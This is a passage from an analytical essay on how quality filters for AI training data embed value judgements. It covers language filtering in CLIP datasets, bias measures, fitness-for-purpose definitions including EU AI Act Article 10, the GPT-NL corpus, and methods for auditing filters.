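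Two of the benchmarks, ImageNet and COCO, are standard. COCO tests how well a model matches images with captions. The others were designed to cover more of the world. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from 63 countries, along with each household's monthly income. GeoDE contains images of everyday objects from six regions. In a third test, models name 884 landmarks in 84 countries. MaRVL consists of concepts and images chosen by native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish.

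| Test | English only | Worldwide, translated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% | −2.1 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.3% | 54.0% | −5.3 |
| COCO, finding the image | 42.9% | 37.8% | −5.1 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 50.0% | +1.4 |
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 49.5% | +5.6 |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.8% | +1.0 |
| MaRVL | 68.3% | 70.0% | +1.7 |

English-only data look better in the first three rows and worse in the last four, so a developer's conclusion would depend on which rows they looked at. Some of the English-only models' errors had a pattern. The models mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal.

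The English-only models recognised 62.4% of objects in the richest group of Dollar Street households, but 29.9% in households with up to $200 a month. Training on worldwide data reduced this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. Accuracy on Dollar Street also rose overall, and rose most for poorer households, so the gap did not narrow merely because results for the rich got worse.

Translation contributed to these gains. With the original captions, the worldwide models were clearly better on landmarks, but their advantages on Dollar Street and GeoDE were within the margins of error. The tests use English names for objects, which probably puts a model trained on many languages at a disadvantage.

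*No Filter* mainly provides evidence about filtering by language. The researchers also tried a quality filter, using a model trained on worldwide data to remove the roughly 60% of image-caption pairs that matched worst. With this filter, worldwide data still did better than English-only data on Dollar Street and landmarks and worse on ImageNet and COCO, while there was almost no difference on GeoDE. The experiment therefore counts against filters that favour English, including CLIP filters, but not against every attempt to remove mismatched captions.

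### Is the trade-off forced?

A defender might accept the table's results but argue that developers have to choose. If most customers use English, doing somewhat worse on Iranian towers is a necessary tradeoff for a good product. The researchers tested whether developers do have to choose by combining the two kinds of data in different ways.

| Training data | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
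| English only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| Worldwide for five sixths of training, then English | 70.3% | 45.9% |
| Five parts English to one part worldwide, mixed throughout | 70.3% | 46.4% |
| Equal parts, mixed throughout | 69.7% | 48.3% |
| Worldwide only | 68.2% | 49.5% |

The models in the second and third rows match the English-only model on ImageNet, within the margin of error, and beat it by at least two points on landmarks. On these two tests, English-only training is therefore the worse choice, however one weighs them. A company that already has a worldwide model also doesn't need to train another from scratch, because a short final period of training on English is often enough.

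The trade-off returns in the rows below. The last row scores three points higher than the third on landmarks but two points lower on ImageNet, and the results don't determine whether the gain is worth the loss. The remedy removes an unnecessary sacrifice, but developers must still choose between the two, and *No Filter* advises them to do so with the model's intended use in mind.

Nguyen and colleagues avoided part of the sacrifice another way, by combining the pairs that ranked best by their original captions with those that ranked best by their translated ones. They included an image twice if it appeared in both sets. After long training, a model trained on the combined set scored 45.6% on ImageNet, compared with 41.4% for a model trained on the usual selection, and its average over the DataComp tests was 2.1 points higher.

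In shorter training runs, Nguyen and colleagues found that using only English captions was the worst option even on ImageNet, at 28.3% against 31.6% for the usual selection. This seems to contradict *No Filter*, in which English-only data helped. The results probably differ because Nguyen and colleagues started from a much smaller pool, where keeping only English captions left just 16 million pairs. Whether filtering for English improves scores may therefore depend on how much English data a team already has.

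*Meta CLIP 2* (2025) describes the most direct attempt to end the trade-off. For each language, the team compiled a list of words, phrases and article titles, mostly from Wikipedia, and searched the captions for them instead of ranking pairs by CLIP score. It then limited the share of the dataset that the most common entries could take up. According to the paper's slides, the lists covered 329 languages, and the final dataset had 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them English. The largest model scored 81.3% on ImageNet, 0.8 points more than its English-only counterpart. On its website, the team describes the outcome as "mutual benefits between languages rather than forcing them to compete".

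That outcome required a large model and a longer training run. Smaller models trained on all languages still did worse in English than English-only ones. The team also showed the multilingual model 2.3 times as many pairs during training, so that adding other languages would not reduce the amount of English it was shown. DataComp's rules would not allow this because they fix the number of pairs, so every Turkish caption replaces another caption. Part of the competition between languages therefore comes from the design of the contest. Meta's method also involves value judgements, since it relies on the subjects that Wikipedia's editors in each language have chosen to write about.

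DatologyAI's *Turning the curse of multilinguality into a blessing with principled data curation* reports similar evidence for text, from experiments with 13 languages. The company attributes many of the losses seen in multilingual training to correctable problems with the quality and mix of the data, not to a limit on how much a model can learn. This conclusion suits DatologyAI's business, which is selling data curation, but it is compatible with Meta's result.

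A developer can therefore no longer assume that good performance in English requires discarding other languages. Including them may still cost more, and whether to do so is a decision about whom the model should serve.

### Ninety billion pairs of no apparent value

The choice of tests also affects whether data seem worth collecting. Wang and colleagues compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion distinct image-text pairs from the web, with almost no filtering. Each model processed 100 billion pairs in total, so the smaller dataset was repeated ten times and the larger one was used once. The table shows average error rates for the largest model.

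| Tests | 10 billion distinct pairs | 100 billion distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmarks | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Cultural diversity | 41.8% | 39.5% |
| Retrieval in 36 languages | 43.3% | 41.6% |

The extra 90 billion pairs appear to add nothing to scores on the standard benchmarks. They improved results on the other tests, and the improvement in cultural diversity was statistically significant. The gains were larger for languages that are rare online. Telugu, for example, makes up less than 0.04% of the data, so only an enormous collection contains much of it.

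Wang and colleagues also found that they could help such languages with little loss of accuracy on ImageNet. They took seven languages that together made up 0.8% of the data and raised each to 1%. In one test, the error for Swahili captions fell from 79% to 66% while the error on ImageNet rose by 0.3 points, so a developer who judged the change by ImageNet alone would have rejected it.

### The same photographs, different questions

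Adding tests of cultural diversity does not settle which filter is best, because those tests can give conflicting results. For example, two tests based on Dollar Street conflicted when Wang and colleagues compared random English pairs with pairs selected by CLIP or by a multilingual classifier. One test was to identify the object in a photograph, and the other was to identify the country the photograph came from.

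| Training data | Error in naming the object | Error in naming the country |
|---|---|---|
| Random English pairs | 49.4% | 72.5% |
| English pairs selected by CLIP score | 51.4% | 82.8% |
| Pairs selected by the multilingual classifier | 47.1% | 87.8% |

The multilingual classifier produced the best model for the first question and the worst for the second. Its poor average for cultural diversity comes largely from tests about places, and someone has to decide how much each kind of test should count. Recognising a stove in an unfamiliar kitchen is clearly useful to the people who live there. Guessing where someone took a photograph may help a travel guide, but the person in the picture might prefer that the model couldn't do it.

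Ranking by the gap in accuracy between rich and poor gives another order. The next table shows accuracy in naming objects for the lowest and highest income groups.

| Training data | Poorest households | Richest households | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random English pairs | 33.0% | 65.7% | 32.7 |
| English pairs selected by CLIP score | 32.1% | 62.2% | 30.1 |
| Pairs selected by the multilingual classifier | 33.3% | 67.3% | 33.9 |

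The CLIP filter produced the smallest gap between rich and poor households, but mainly by making the model worse for the rich. All four income groups did worse than with random pairs. With the multilingual classifier, every group did better, but the gap was the widest. Some of the differences are small, especially for the poorest households. But anyone who wants a single fairness score must still decide whether to reward equality or the best result for the worst-off group, and the two can favour different filters.

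### Better scores and social associations

A filter chosen because it raises benchmark scores may also change a model in ways that the benchmarks don't measure. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) looked for such effects in 131 existing CLIP models by measuring how strongly each model associates different groups with pleasant or unpleasant things.

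For an image or word *w*, they took its average similarity to a set of pleasant items and subtracted its average similarity to a set of unpleasant ones. If *s(w)* is the result, the difference between two groups *X* and *Y* is

*d* = (average *s* in *X* − average *s* in *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* in both groups

Suppose pictures of flowers average 0.05, pictures of insects average −0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.04. Then *d* is 0.06 / 0.04 = 1.5, a strong association of flowers with pleasantness. The researchers made the same comparison for musical instruments and weapons, and for social groups defined by race, gender and age.

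They then used a regression to estimate how *d* varies with the training data for models of the same size and design. Differences between datasets were often statistically significant, but differences between model designs were not. Models trained on DataComp data had a *d* about 0.36 higher than models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic word. The difference from CC12M was 0.61 for data chosen by a Data Filtering Network, a neural network designed to select pairs that improve scores. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for performance tends to strengthen bias.

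This evidence is observational. The researchers compared datasets that also differ in their sources, rather than filtering one raw dataset in different ways. They used an unusual baseline, CC12M, because they expected it to show the least bias. The figures also do not follow a simple order. The coefficient for the family of datasets named after DataComp's pool, some of them only lightly filtered, was slightly higher than the one for DataComp itself.

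The regression also combines the tests about social groups with those about flowers and weapons. Models with better benchmark scores associated flowers and instruments much more strongly with pleasantness, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.78. This may only be because they had learned more about the world. The results for social groups were mixed. Most correlations for race and age were not significant, but better models associated women with pleasantness less strongly, relative to men, in two of the four versions of the gender test.

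Wang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison and found that CLIP filtering reduced a model's tendency to label random pictures "Male". The earlier finding used a different measure of bias, so both can be true. Together they give no reason to expect that filtering for performance always makes social bias worse, or that higher scores will fix it.

### Would enough benchmarks restore neutrality?

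Defenders can reply that all these problems come from using too few tests. If ImageNet favours western pictures, developers can add Dollar Street, landmark tests and tests in more languages until the benchmarks are broad enough to be fair to everyone.

More tests would help because they expose losses that a narrow set misses. If one dataset does at least as well as another on every test that anyone cares about, a developer can prefer it without deciding which tests matter most. Removing corrupted files probably meets this standard, and the mixtures in *No Filter* met it for two tests. However, the standard is hard to meet across a wide range of tests. When Nguyen and colleagues compared selections of equal size, choosing pairs by their translated captions improved 28 of the 38 DataComp results but not the other ten.

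When benchmark results conflict, a developer who wants one winner has to combine them, and the method can decide the outcome. An equal-weight average of the seven rows in the first *No Filter* table favours English-only data by 0.4 points. But two of those rows come from COCO, and if COCO counts as one test instead of two, worldwide data win by 0.4 points. The models and scores are the same in both cases, and weighting rows equally and weighting tests equally both sound neutral.

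DataComp already had a fairly broad set of 38 tests, including Dollar Street and GeoDE, yet the winning filter required English captions. Each test has a small weight in the average, so a loss of ten points on GeoDE would lower the total by only about a quarter of a point. GeoDE's own score is the accuracy in the region where the model does worst, but most of the other tests have no such rule. Either approach is defensible, but choosing between them is a judgement about fairness.

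Breadth is also hard to recognise, even with a test that appears to check cultural knowledge. Crossmodal-3600 is a retrieval test with 100 pictures for each of 36 languages. With English captions or translations, *No Filter* found no significant difference on it between models trained on English-only data and models trained on worldwide data. However, most of the pictures from non-western countries seemed to have been taken by tourists, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars. A developer who added this test could see no loss and wrongly conclude that English-only data had done no harm.

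A developer cannot avoid choosing between tests by including every possible one. Many people would want a benchmark to penalise FineWeb-Edu's filter for making a model worse at predicting African American English, but few would want it to penalise the filter for making the model worse at predicting 4chan posts. A benchmark can measure both equally well, so the reason for including only one has to come from a view about what a model should be good at.

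## Quality as fitness for a purpose

The strongest philosophical defence of neutrality is that "high-quality" is short for "high-quality for this purpose". If a developer decides in advance that a model should be good at answering questions about Dutch law, whether a collection of court rulings helps is a matter of fact, and people should reach the same answer whatever they think of lawyers. This defence doesn't require a list of features that all good data share.

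The idea can be put as a formula. Let *U*(*D*) be how well a model serves the purpose after training on dataset *D*. The value of an item *x* is

value of *x* = *U*(*D* with *x*) − *U*(*D* without *x*)

Suppose adding the rulings raises the share of legal questions a model answers correctly from 70% to 76%, but lowers readers' average rating of its bedtime stories from 8.0 to 7.8. The rulings are good data for answering legal questions and slightly bad data for writing bedtime stories, and the two findings do not conflict. Their value also depends on the rest of the dataset, since the ten-thousandth ruling on parking fines adds less than the first. Developers usually estimate *U* with benchmarks, so the defence works only if those benchmarks match the purpose.

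### From business records to AI standards

The idea comes from manufacturing, where Joseph Juran, an American engineer and management consultant, defined a product's quality as its fitness for use. *Beyond accuracy* (Wang and Strong, 1996) defined data quality as "data that are fit for use by data consumers", and *The Product approach to data quality and fitness for use* (Neely, 2005) built a theory of data quality on Juran's principles.

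Wang and Strong thought that researchers could not work out from theory what makes data fit for use, so they ran two surveys. In the first, 137 people who had used data at work produced a list of 179 attributes. In the second, 355 alumni of an American business programme rated the importance of 118 attributes. Wang and Strong grouped the attributes statistically and then had 30 more people sort the groups, which left 15 dimensions in four categories.

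| Category | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation |
| Contextual | Added value, relevance, timeliness, completeness, appropriate amount |
| Representational | Interpretability, ease of understanding, consistency, conciseness |
| Accessibility | Ease of access, security |

Wang and Strong's first category, quality that data have "in their own right", gives only limited support to a purpose-free notion of quality. It includes a source's reputation, which depends on whose opinion counts. Wang and Strong had also expected completeness to belong with accuracy, but moved it after 12 of 18 participants linked it to the user's task. Their framework was designed for business records, such as customer addresses, which can be right or wrong in a way that a poem can't.

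Current standards still tie quality to use, but let the organisation using the data set the requirements. The international standard *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (ISO/IEC, 2024) requires that data "meet the organization's data requirements for a specified context". In Wang and Strong's surveys, the people who used data judged what mattered, whereas under the standard the people who later use an organisation's chatbot may have no say.

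### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be fit for the system's purpose. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". It also requires them, "to the best extent possible", to contain no errors and to be complete "in view of the intended purpose". The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and must reflect the place and setting of use as far as the purpose requires.

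According to the Commission's non-binding summary on the same page, high-risk systems must use "high-quality" data that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The summary mentions the context of use later, but this sentence drops "sufficiently", "to the best extent possible" and "in view of the intended purpose". Without them, a requirement that data fit one purpose starts to read like a description of good data in general.

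Article 10 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The amendment also replaced the article's fifth paragraph, which let developers process sensitive personal data to detect bias, with a broader permission in a new Article 4a.

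*AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the European standard on datasets as still under development in July. The standard will define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Someone will still have to decide how much of each is enough. The group drafting the standard faced a similar difficulty. Its head, Davenport (2025), reported in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* that the group had left out the paragraph on sensitive data partly because it didn't know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

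The people who write the standard will therefore influence what counts as good data. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness about how standards organisations write such standards.

### Characterising and appraising

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished two kinds of value judgement. A characterising judgement estimates how far something meets a standard, while an appraising judgement approves or disapproves, and so depends on whether the standard is a good one. A physiologist who concludes from a blood sample that an animal is anaemic makes a characterising judgement. This takes skill, because anaemia has no sharp boundary, but it does not commit the physiologist to the appraising judgement that anaemia is bad. Nagel was answering critics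 who held that social scientists cannot describe human conduct without evaluating it.

The same distinction applies to quality filters.

| Filter | Characterising judgement | Appraising judgement |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | This page deserves 3 points out of 5 for educational value | A model should learn mainly from educational pages |
| CLIP score | This alt-text closely matches its image | Good captions name what is visible |
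| Aesthetic score | The raters would give this image 6.5 on average | An image generator should follow these raters' taste |
| C4 blocklist | This page contains a listed word | A model should not learn from pages with such words |

Evidence can settle most disputes about the middle column. For instance, a classifier gave a customer's tea review a higher educational score after it was rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, which was probably an error. But testing the classifier can't show that a model should learn mainly from educational pages.

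Nagel's distinction supports the defence by showing that a developer can measure a dataset's fitness for a purpose without endorsing that purpose. But a developer who calls a dataset "high-quality" and recommends it to everybody is also appraising it. Even characterising a dataset can involve values, since judging a borderline case involves inductive risk.

### Whose purpose?

The defence fits hiring software better than it fits a general-purpose language model. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) point out in *Language Models*, an introductory guide, that people want to use these models for thousands of things that bear little resemblance to researchers' standard tests. A developer can reply that being useful to many people is itself a purpose, but it is a very loose one. Serrano and colleagues note that engineers told only to supply a town with electricity cannot build a power plant, because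 they also need to know the output, the budget and the acceptable environmental damage.

To make "useful to many people" equally precise, a developer has to decide how much each use counts. As with conflicting benchmarks, those weights can determine whether the data is judged high-quality. The AI Act avoids this problem for high-risk systems by tying Article 10 to a system's intended purpose. It covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter and, according to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025), regulates them by their capabilities instead.

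A second objection is that choosing a purpose is a value judgment. A large collection of scam emails is excellent data for a model that writes scams, but that gives no decent person a reason to train one. Defenders can answer that all applied science works this way, since a toxicologist can report which dose kills without recommending it. This is a good answer as long as the developer keeps stating the purpose.

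The people affected by a system may not share its purpose. An employer may want hiring software to shorten a pile of applications cheaply, while the applicants want a fair hearing. In the lecture slides *The Challenge & Paradox of Data Quality*, Shklovski includes the people affected among the things to consider when assessing data, and concludes that purely technical means cannot settle data quality. One example is a medical AI project that collected data in one country for use in another. Participants discussed whether their labels should include "aortic unfolding", a phrase one of them remembered from reports in an East African country. Labels without it might suit doctors in one country but miss a finding familiar to doctors in the other.

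Developers can partly meet this objection by giving the affected people a say. Serrano and colleagues consider it vital that real users help define a task. Article 10 gives some protection to people who are not customers, because its requirement for suitable statistical properties covers the job applicants as well as the employer. But the people consulted will not always agree, and someone still has to choose when they don't.

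### Separate data for separate uses

Serrano and colleagues write that what counts as "better" data is "a subjective question of values and norms". They hope developers will customise data for different communities and applications, and they question the assumption that one large model will eventually be best for everyone. They use the phrase "runs for a long time" to show why data that suit one use can fail in another. The phrase is high praise for an electric toothbrush but a doubtful compliment in a film review.

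Wang and Strong describe an early attempt at customisation, a US Navy prototype in which a pilot or planner specified the task and the system considered the location, age and resolution of the images required. The same photograph could be good for one mission and useless for another, so nobody had to give it a single ranking for all missions.

The fitness defence is most convincing in cases like this, because a narrow purpose leaves fewer competing uses to weigh. But customisation has limits. Serrano and colleagues noted in 2023 that only a few companies could afford to customise large models. Costs have fallen since, but a small community may still not have enough text to train one. Its members may also want different things. Some speakers of a dialect might welcome a chatbot that writes in it, while others might find the imitation insulting.

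Defenders of general-purpose datasets can also reply that most purposes require much the same data. The philosopher John Rawls argued that some goods, such as liberties and income, are useful to people whatever else they want from life. "High-quality" data could similarly be data that help with almost any purpose. Whether such data exist depends on how much the data required for different purposes overlap.

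### Five items

| Item | Good data for | Poor data for |
|---|---|---|
| A corrupted file | Software that detects damaged files | Almost everything else |
| A cookie notice repeated a million times | A study of how websites ask for consent | A chatbot, after the first few copies |
| A poem in dialect | A writing assistant for people who speak the dialect | An app that teaches standard spelling by example |
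| A historical archive of racist speech | A historian's search tool or a hate-speech detector | A model that writes children's stories |
| A correct caption in Telugu | Image search for Telugu speakers | An image model that handles only English |

A corrupted file comes closest to being bad data for every purpose. Even a developer of file-repair software would usually need an intact copy to compare it with.

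A text's value depends on the rest of the dataset. One copy of the cookie notice might help a chatbot explain what cookies are, but the millionth adds nothing and takes up space. However, a researcher who wants to know how many websites use the same wording needs the duplicates, and removing them would erase that information.

Purposes are more evenly split between those the dialect poem suits and those it doesn't. It is a poor example of standard spelling, but a spelling checker might still need such poems to tell dialect from mistakes. Training a contract-drafting assistant on it would probably not help and would do very little harm.

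The quality of the racist archive depends largely on how a developer uses it. If each text keeps its date and source, a model can learn who used racist insults and when. Without that information, it may learn the insults as ordinary speech. The archive would also be excellent material for a propagandist, so the most important question may be which purposes are acceptable.

The Telugu caption is accurate, but Wang and Strong give foreign-language data as an example of data that a consumer cannot interpret. By their categories, the caption could have high intrinsic quality but low representational quality for an English-speaking developer. But that developer does not need to read it, whereas someone searching for pictures in Telugu does. The caption might even help train an English-language model, since such pairs improved results on English tests in Nguyen and colleagues' translation experiment.

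The idea of all-purpose quality is partly right. Damaged files are poor training data for any model, and surplus copies are poor training data for nearly all models. Together they make up a large share of what pipelines discard. But the quality of a poem, an archive or a caption depends on the model's purpose, and critics of quality filters are mostly concerned with items like these.

### Declared aims in the GPT-NL corpus

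The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs funds GPT-NL, a language model for Dutch and English. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the public part of its training data, which contains about 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 48 billion of German and Danish, and 232 billion of computer code. The developers say they selected data that was useful for the model's main capabilities, carried a licence allowing commercial use, and did not contain a large amount of harmful or biased text. They based their idea of "useful" on the view that a language model works best when it interprets information from reliable databases, so they did not try to cover everything on the web.

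| Excluded material | Reason |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Its licence might require the finished model to carry the same terms |
| Text with licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation | Companies should be able to use the model |
| Reddit | Risk of offensive, discriminatory or outdated opinions |
| Most of Common Crawl | Unclear permission, and the same risk of harmful text |
| Languages other than Dutch, Frisian, English, German and Danish | Outside the intended use |

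GPT-NL's training data leaves out Wikipedia, which the GPT-3 team had treated as a model of good text, for reasons unrelated to its writing. In its place, the GPT-NL team used software to turn facts from Wikidata into Dutch sentences, such as one stating that Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange. The team considers these sentences worse than human writing. This fits Shklovski's observation that EU regulation makes legal compliance a dimension of data quality that constrains the others.

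The licence rule removed nearly all the Dutch web text. Van Oort and colleagues began with 2.8 million Dutch pages that showed some sign of an open licence. To avoid including pages with wrongly identified licences, they kept only sites they had checked by hand, which left 37 million words.

The aims also shape the kind of Dutch that remains. Municipal council documents supply 39% of the Dutch tokens, and court rulings, parliamentary papers and other government documents bring the official share to about 63%. Another 17% comes from machine translations of English and Spanish YouTube transcripts. The corpus therefore probably contains little of what Dutch speakers write to one another. The finished model's training data also includes about 25 billion Dutch tokens licensed privately from news publishers and other partners, which should make the mixture less official.

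The team had to deal with two of the five test items. It noticed that its language filter could score dialect as "less Dutch" and discard it, so people inspected borderline examples and adjusted the thresholds for each collection. It also found a lot of harmful content in historical archives. These did poorly on the third aim but well on the first, because they contain so much about Dutch culture, and the team decided to keep them. It generally planned to repeat riskier collections less often in training, and published a risk level for each collection so that other developers could decide differently.

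The team's three declared aims did not settle what to do when two of them conflicted, so the team had to judge which mattered more. Declaring the aims also does not mean that everyone shares them. The Telugu caption is out of scope, and so is text in Papiamento, which many people speak on Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands. Papiamento speakers can find out exactly why the corpus leaves out their language, but that does not make the corpus more useful to them.

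## How the values in a filter are brought to light

The GPT-NL team said what it left out of its corpus and why. Most developers say much less, so researchers have to infer a filter's values from the data it keeps, its makers' records or their papers, depending on what the researchers want to learn.

| Method | What researchers need | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting pass rates | The filter and the raw dataset | Which groups lose more items | Why they lose them |
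| Regression on the origin of texts | The filter, and facts about where the texts come from | Which features go with low scores, other things being equal | Whether those features cause the low scores |
| Matched items that differ in one trait | A working copy of the filter | Whether changing the trait changes the score | How much the trait matters in real data |
| Reconstruction from public traces | Code, messages, videos and notes | What the makers did and the reasons they gave | Decisions they made in private |
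| Reading dataset papers | Published papers | What a field thinks worth reporting | What a particular team believed |
| Documentation by the makers | The makers' cooperation | Their aims and criteria | Effects they never checked |

### Equal treatment, unequal results

Gaps in pass rates are easy to misread. Hong and colleagues found that a CLIP filter kept 48% of image-text pairs with English text and about 20% of the others. Suppose a filter applies these rates to Groups A and B, which supply 1,000 pairs each. Most of A's captions are in English, while most of B's are in other languages. Group C has the same mix of languages as A, but the filter keeps a smaller share of both its English and its non-English pairs.

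| Group | English pairs kept | Other pairs kept | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 384 of 800 (48%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 42% |
| B | 96 of 200 (48%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 26% |
| C | 240 of 800 (30%) | 16 of 200 (8%) | 26% |

The overall rates for A and B differ by almost 17 percentage points, although the filter treats the two groups alike within each language. Groups B and C have the same overall rate, although the filter treats C much worse. An auditor who saw only the last column would misunderstand both comparisons.

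Language is a possible confounder here, a third factor linked to both the group and the result. A regression can separate the two. For Groups A and B it would give

pass rate = 0.20 + 0.28 × *E* + 0 × *G*

where *E* is 1 for an English caption and 0 for any other, and *G* is 1 for Group B and 0 for Group A. The zero means that belonging to Group B makes no difference once we know the language.

This result shows that the filter does not respond to group membership itself, and suggests that improving how it scores other languages would help. But the filter removes 744 of Group B's 1,000 pairs, compared with 576 for Group A, so a model trained on the filtered data will have fewer examples of whatever Group B photographs. The developer still has to justify the gap between languages.

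Whether an auditor should control for language depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Suppose an auditor compares pictures of dogs with pictures of cats, and the dog pictures happen to come more often from English-language websites. Language is then a distraction, and the auditor should control for it. But if one of the groups is Turkish speakers, writing in Turkish is part of what makes them a group. An auditor who controlled for language would then be answering the strange question of how the filter would treat Turkish speakers if they wrote in English.

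A regression controls only for the factors it includes, and Gururangan and colleagues' regression on schools left out the topics students wrote about.

### Changing one trait at a time

Comparing matched versions of the same item avoids much of this difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues translated captions and kept the images the same, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote pages in the style of Wikipedia, and Xu changed only the skin tone in photographs. If the two versions really differ in only one trait, that trait must explain any difference in their scores.

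It is hard to change only one trait, though. Machine translation adds errors, and rewriting a page may also make it clearer. Some traits have no obvious way to be changed. Nobody can convert a rural student's article into an urban student's version, because the urban student might have chosen a different subject.

A matched test also doesn't show how many items a group loses. Suppose a trait lowers every score by 0.02. The group's pass rate falls by 3 percentage points if 3% of its items would otherwise score less than 0.02 above the threshold, and by 30 points if 30% would. An auditor therefore needs the raw dataset as well as the matched pairs to judge how much the effect matters.

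### Following the makers' traces

None of these measurements shows what the makers were thinking. Ethnographers traditionally learn about a group by spending time with its members. In trace ethnography, researchers instead study the records people leave as they work together online, such as code changes, messages and documentation.

Taylor and colleagues did something similar for the LAION aesthetic predictor when they found the video in which Schuhmann explained that he had combined the rating datasets according to his own taste. Counting pass rates could not have established this. But the video does not prove that his choice caused any particular result, such as the low scores of Cubist paintings. Testing that would require rebuilding the predictor with a different mix of ratings and scoring the paintings again.

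The method also works best when developers make their decisions in public. If a company sets its thresholds in a private meeting, outsiders can't trace how it chose them, so the most open teams tend to give critics the most material. This doesn't mean that those teams made the most questionable choices.

### What 114 dataset papers left out

Where there are no chat logs, researchers can study published papers. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) examined how people who build computer vision datasets describe their work. They compiled a list of 487 datasets and selected 113, including the 13 with more than 4,000 citations. This gave them 114 publications, because they counted two ImageNet papers separately. They recorded facts such as who had labelled the images, then grouped the passages that expressed a view of what matters. They concluded that the field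 favours four values and neglects four others.

| Favoured value | Neglected value | Examples from the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care: slow, thoughtful decisions and fair treatment of the people involved | One team advertised that its labels had cost less than $250. Of 63 papers that used human annotators, 4 reported whether anyone paid them. |
| Universality | Contextuality: attention to a particular place, time or use | ImageNet's makers claimed the "most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". Papers on recognising objects rarely discussed where the pictures came from. |
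| Impartiality | Positionality: acknowledging how one's own background shapes one's view | One team called its photographs "unbiased" because vision researchers had not taken them. Five papers described the annotators' demographics. |
| Model work | Data work | 97 papers presented a new algorithm along with the data. Of 69 web addresses for datasets, 46 still worked. |

Many of the papers also described their data as "high quality". They usually meant that the images were sharp or the labels accurate. Yet some teams thought a good dataset needed some poor photographs, and deliberately included them, because a model would be given similar ones in use.

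A few papers did express the neglected values. The makers of a dataset of children's facial expressions obtained parental consent and went through an ethics review. Another team collected pictures of fish specifically for use in fisheries. These exceptions show that researchers could include such values in a computer vision paper when they wanted to.

The study applies only indirectly to quality filters. Half the datasets in the sample date from 2011 or earlier, and people labelled many of them by hand, whereas a modern filter sorts billions of web items. But older datasets can influence newer ones, as ImageNet influenced DataComp's winning filter.

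### Does silence prove a value?

Scheuerman and colleagues treat what authors leave out as evidence of what those authors do not value. An omission is stronger evidence the more often people who hold a value would mention it.

Suppose that 50 of 100 teams care about fair pay for annotators, and that the other 50 are indifferent and never mention it. If nobody asks about pay, perhaps only 5 of the teams that care will bring it up. That leaves 95 papers without any mention of pay, and 53% of them come from indifferent teams, barely more than the 50% we started with. If a form asks every team about pay, perhaps 45 of the teams that care will answer. That leaves only 55 papers without any mention of pay, and 91% of them come from indifferent teams.

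Fifty-nine of 63 papers leave out annotators' pay, so one more omission is weak evidence about the team behind it and stronger evidence about the field, whose reviewers and editors accepted the papers anyway. The field is also closer to what Scheuerman and colleagues set out to study, since they describe the values as disciplinary and hold conferences and journals partly responsible.

Later evidence also suggests that authors write about what a venue asks for. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares papers in scientific data journals with dataset papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that encourages authors to attach separate documentation. About 58% of the NeurIPS papers discussed social concerns, compared with 12% in the journals, and 65% discussed limits on how far the data generalise, compared with 8%. The venues publish different kinds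 of data, so their rules may not explain the whole difference, but these figures alone don't show that the journals' authors cared less about society.

The reading also involves interpretation. Scheuerman and colleagues did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between readers, though they checked samples of one another's work. They described their own backgrounds, which include sociology and computer science, and accepted that vision researchers might characterise their own values differently. They regard this openness as a strength, and it does help readers judge the study, but it cannot confirm the interpretation. Interviews with the datasets' makers would be a better test, especially of whether the makers saw the four pairs as conflicts, since a team can label images efficiently and still pay its annotators well.

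### Datasheets and data statements

Outsiders would have to infer less if dataset makers explained their choices. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet answers a long list of questions about why a team created a dataset, what it contains, how the team collected, cleaned and labelled it, and how others may use it.

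Bender and Friedman designed data statements specifically for language data. A data statement covers the variety of language, the characteristics of the speakers and annotators, and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. A data statement for the GPT-3 filter might have described the reference corpus as coming largely from edited writing and from links that Reddit users liked.

Such documents make an omission more informative, because they contain the same questions for every team. But a team can answer accurately without revealing much about its values. For example, "We removed pages that scored below 3" fully describes a step but doesn't give the reason for it. Scheuerman and colleagues observe that, apart from data statements, existing templates offer little clear guidance on stating one's values.

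### Lessons from archives

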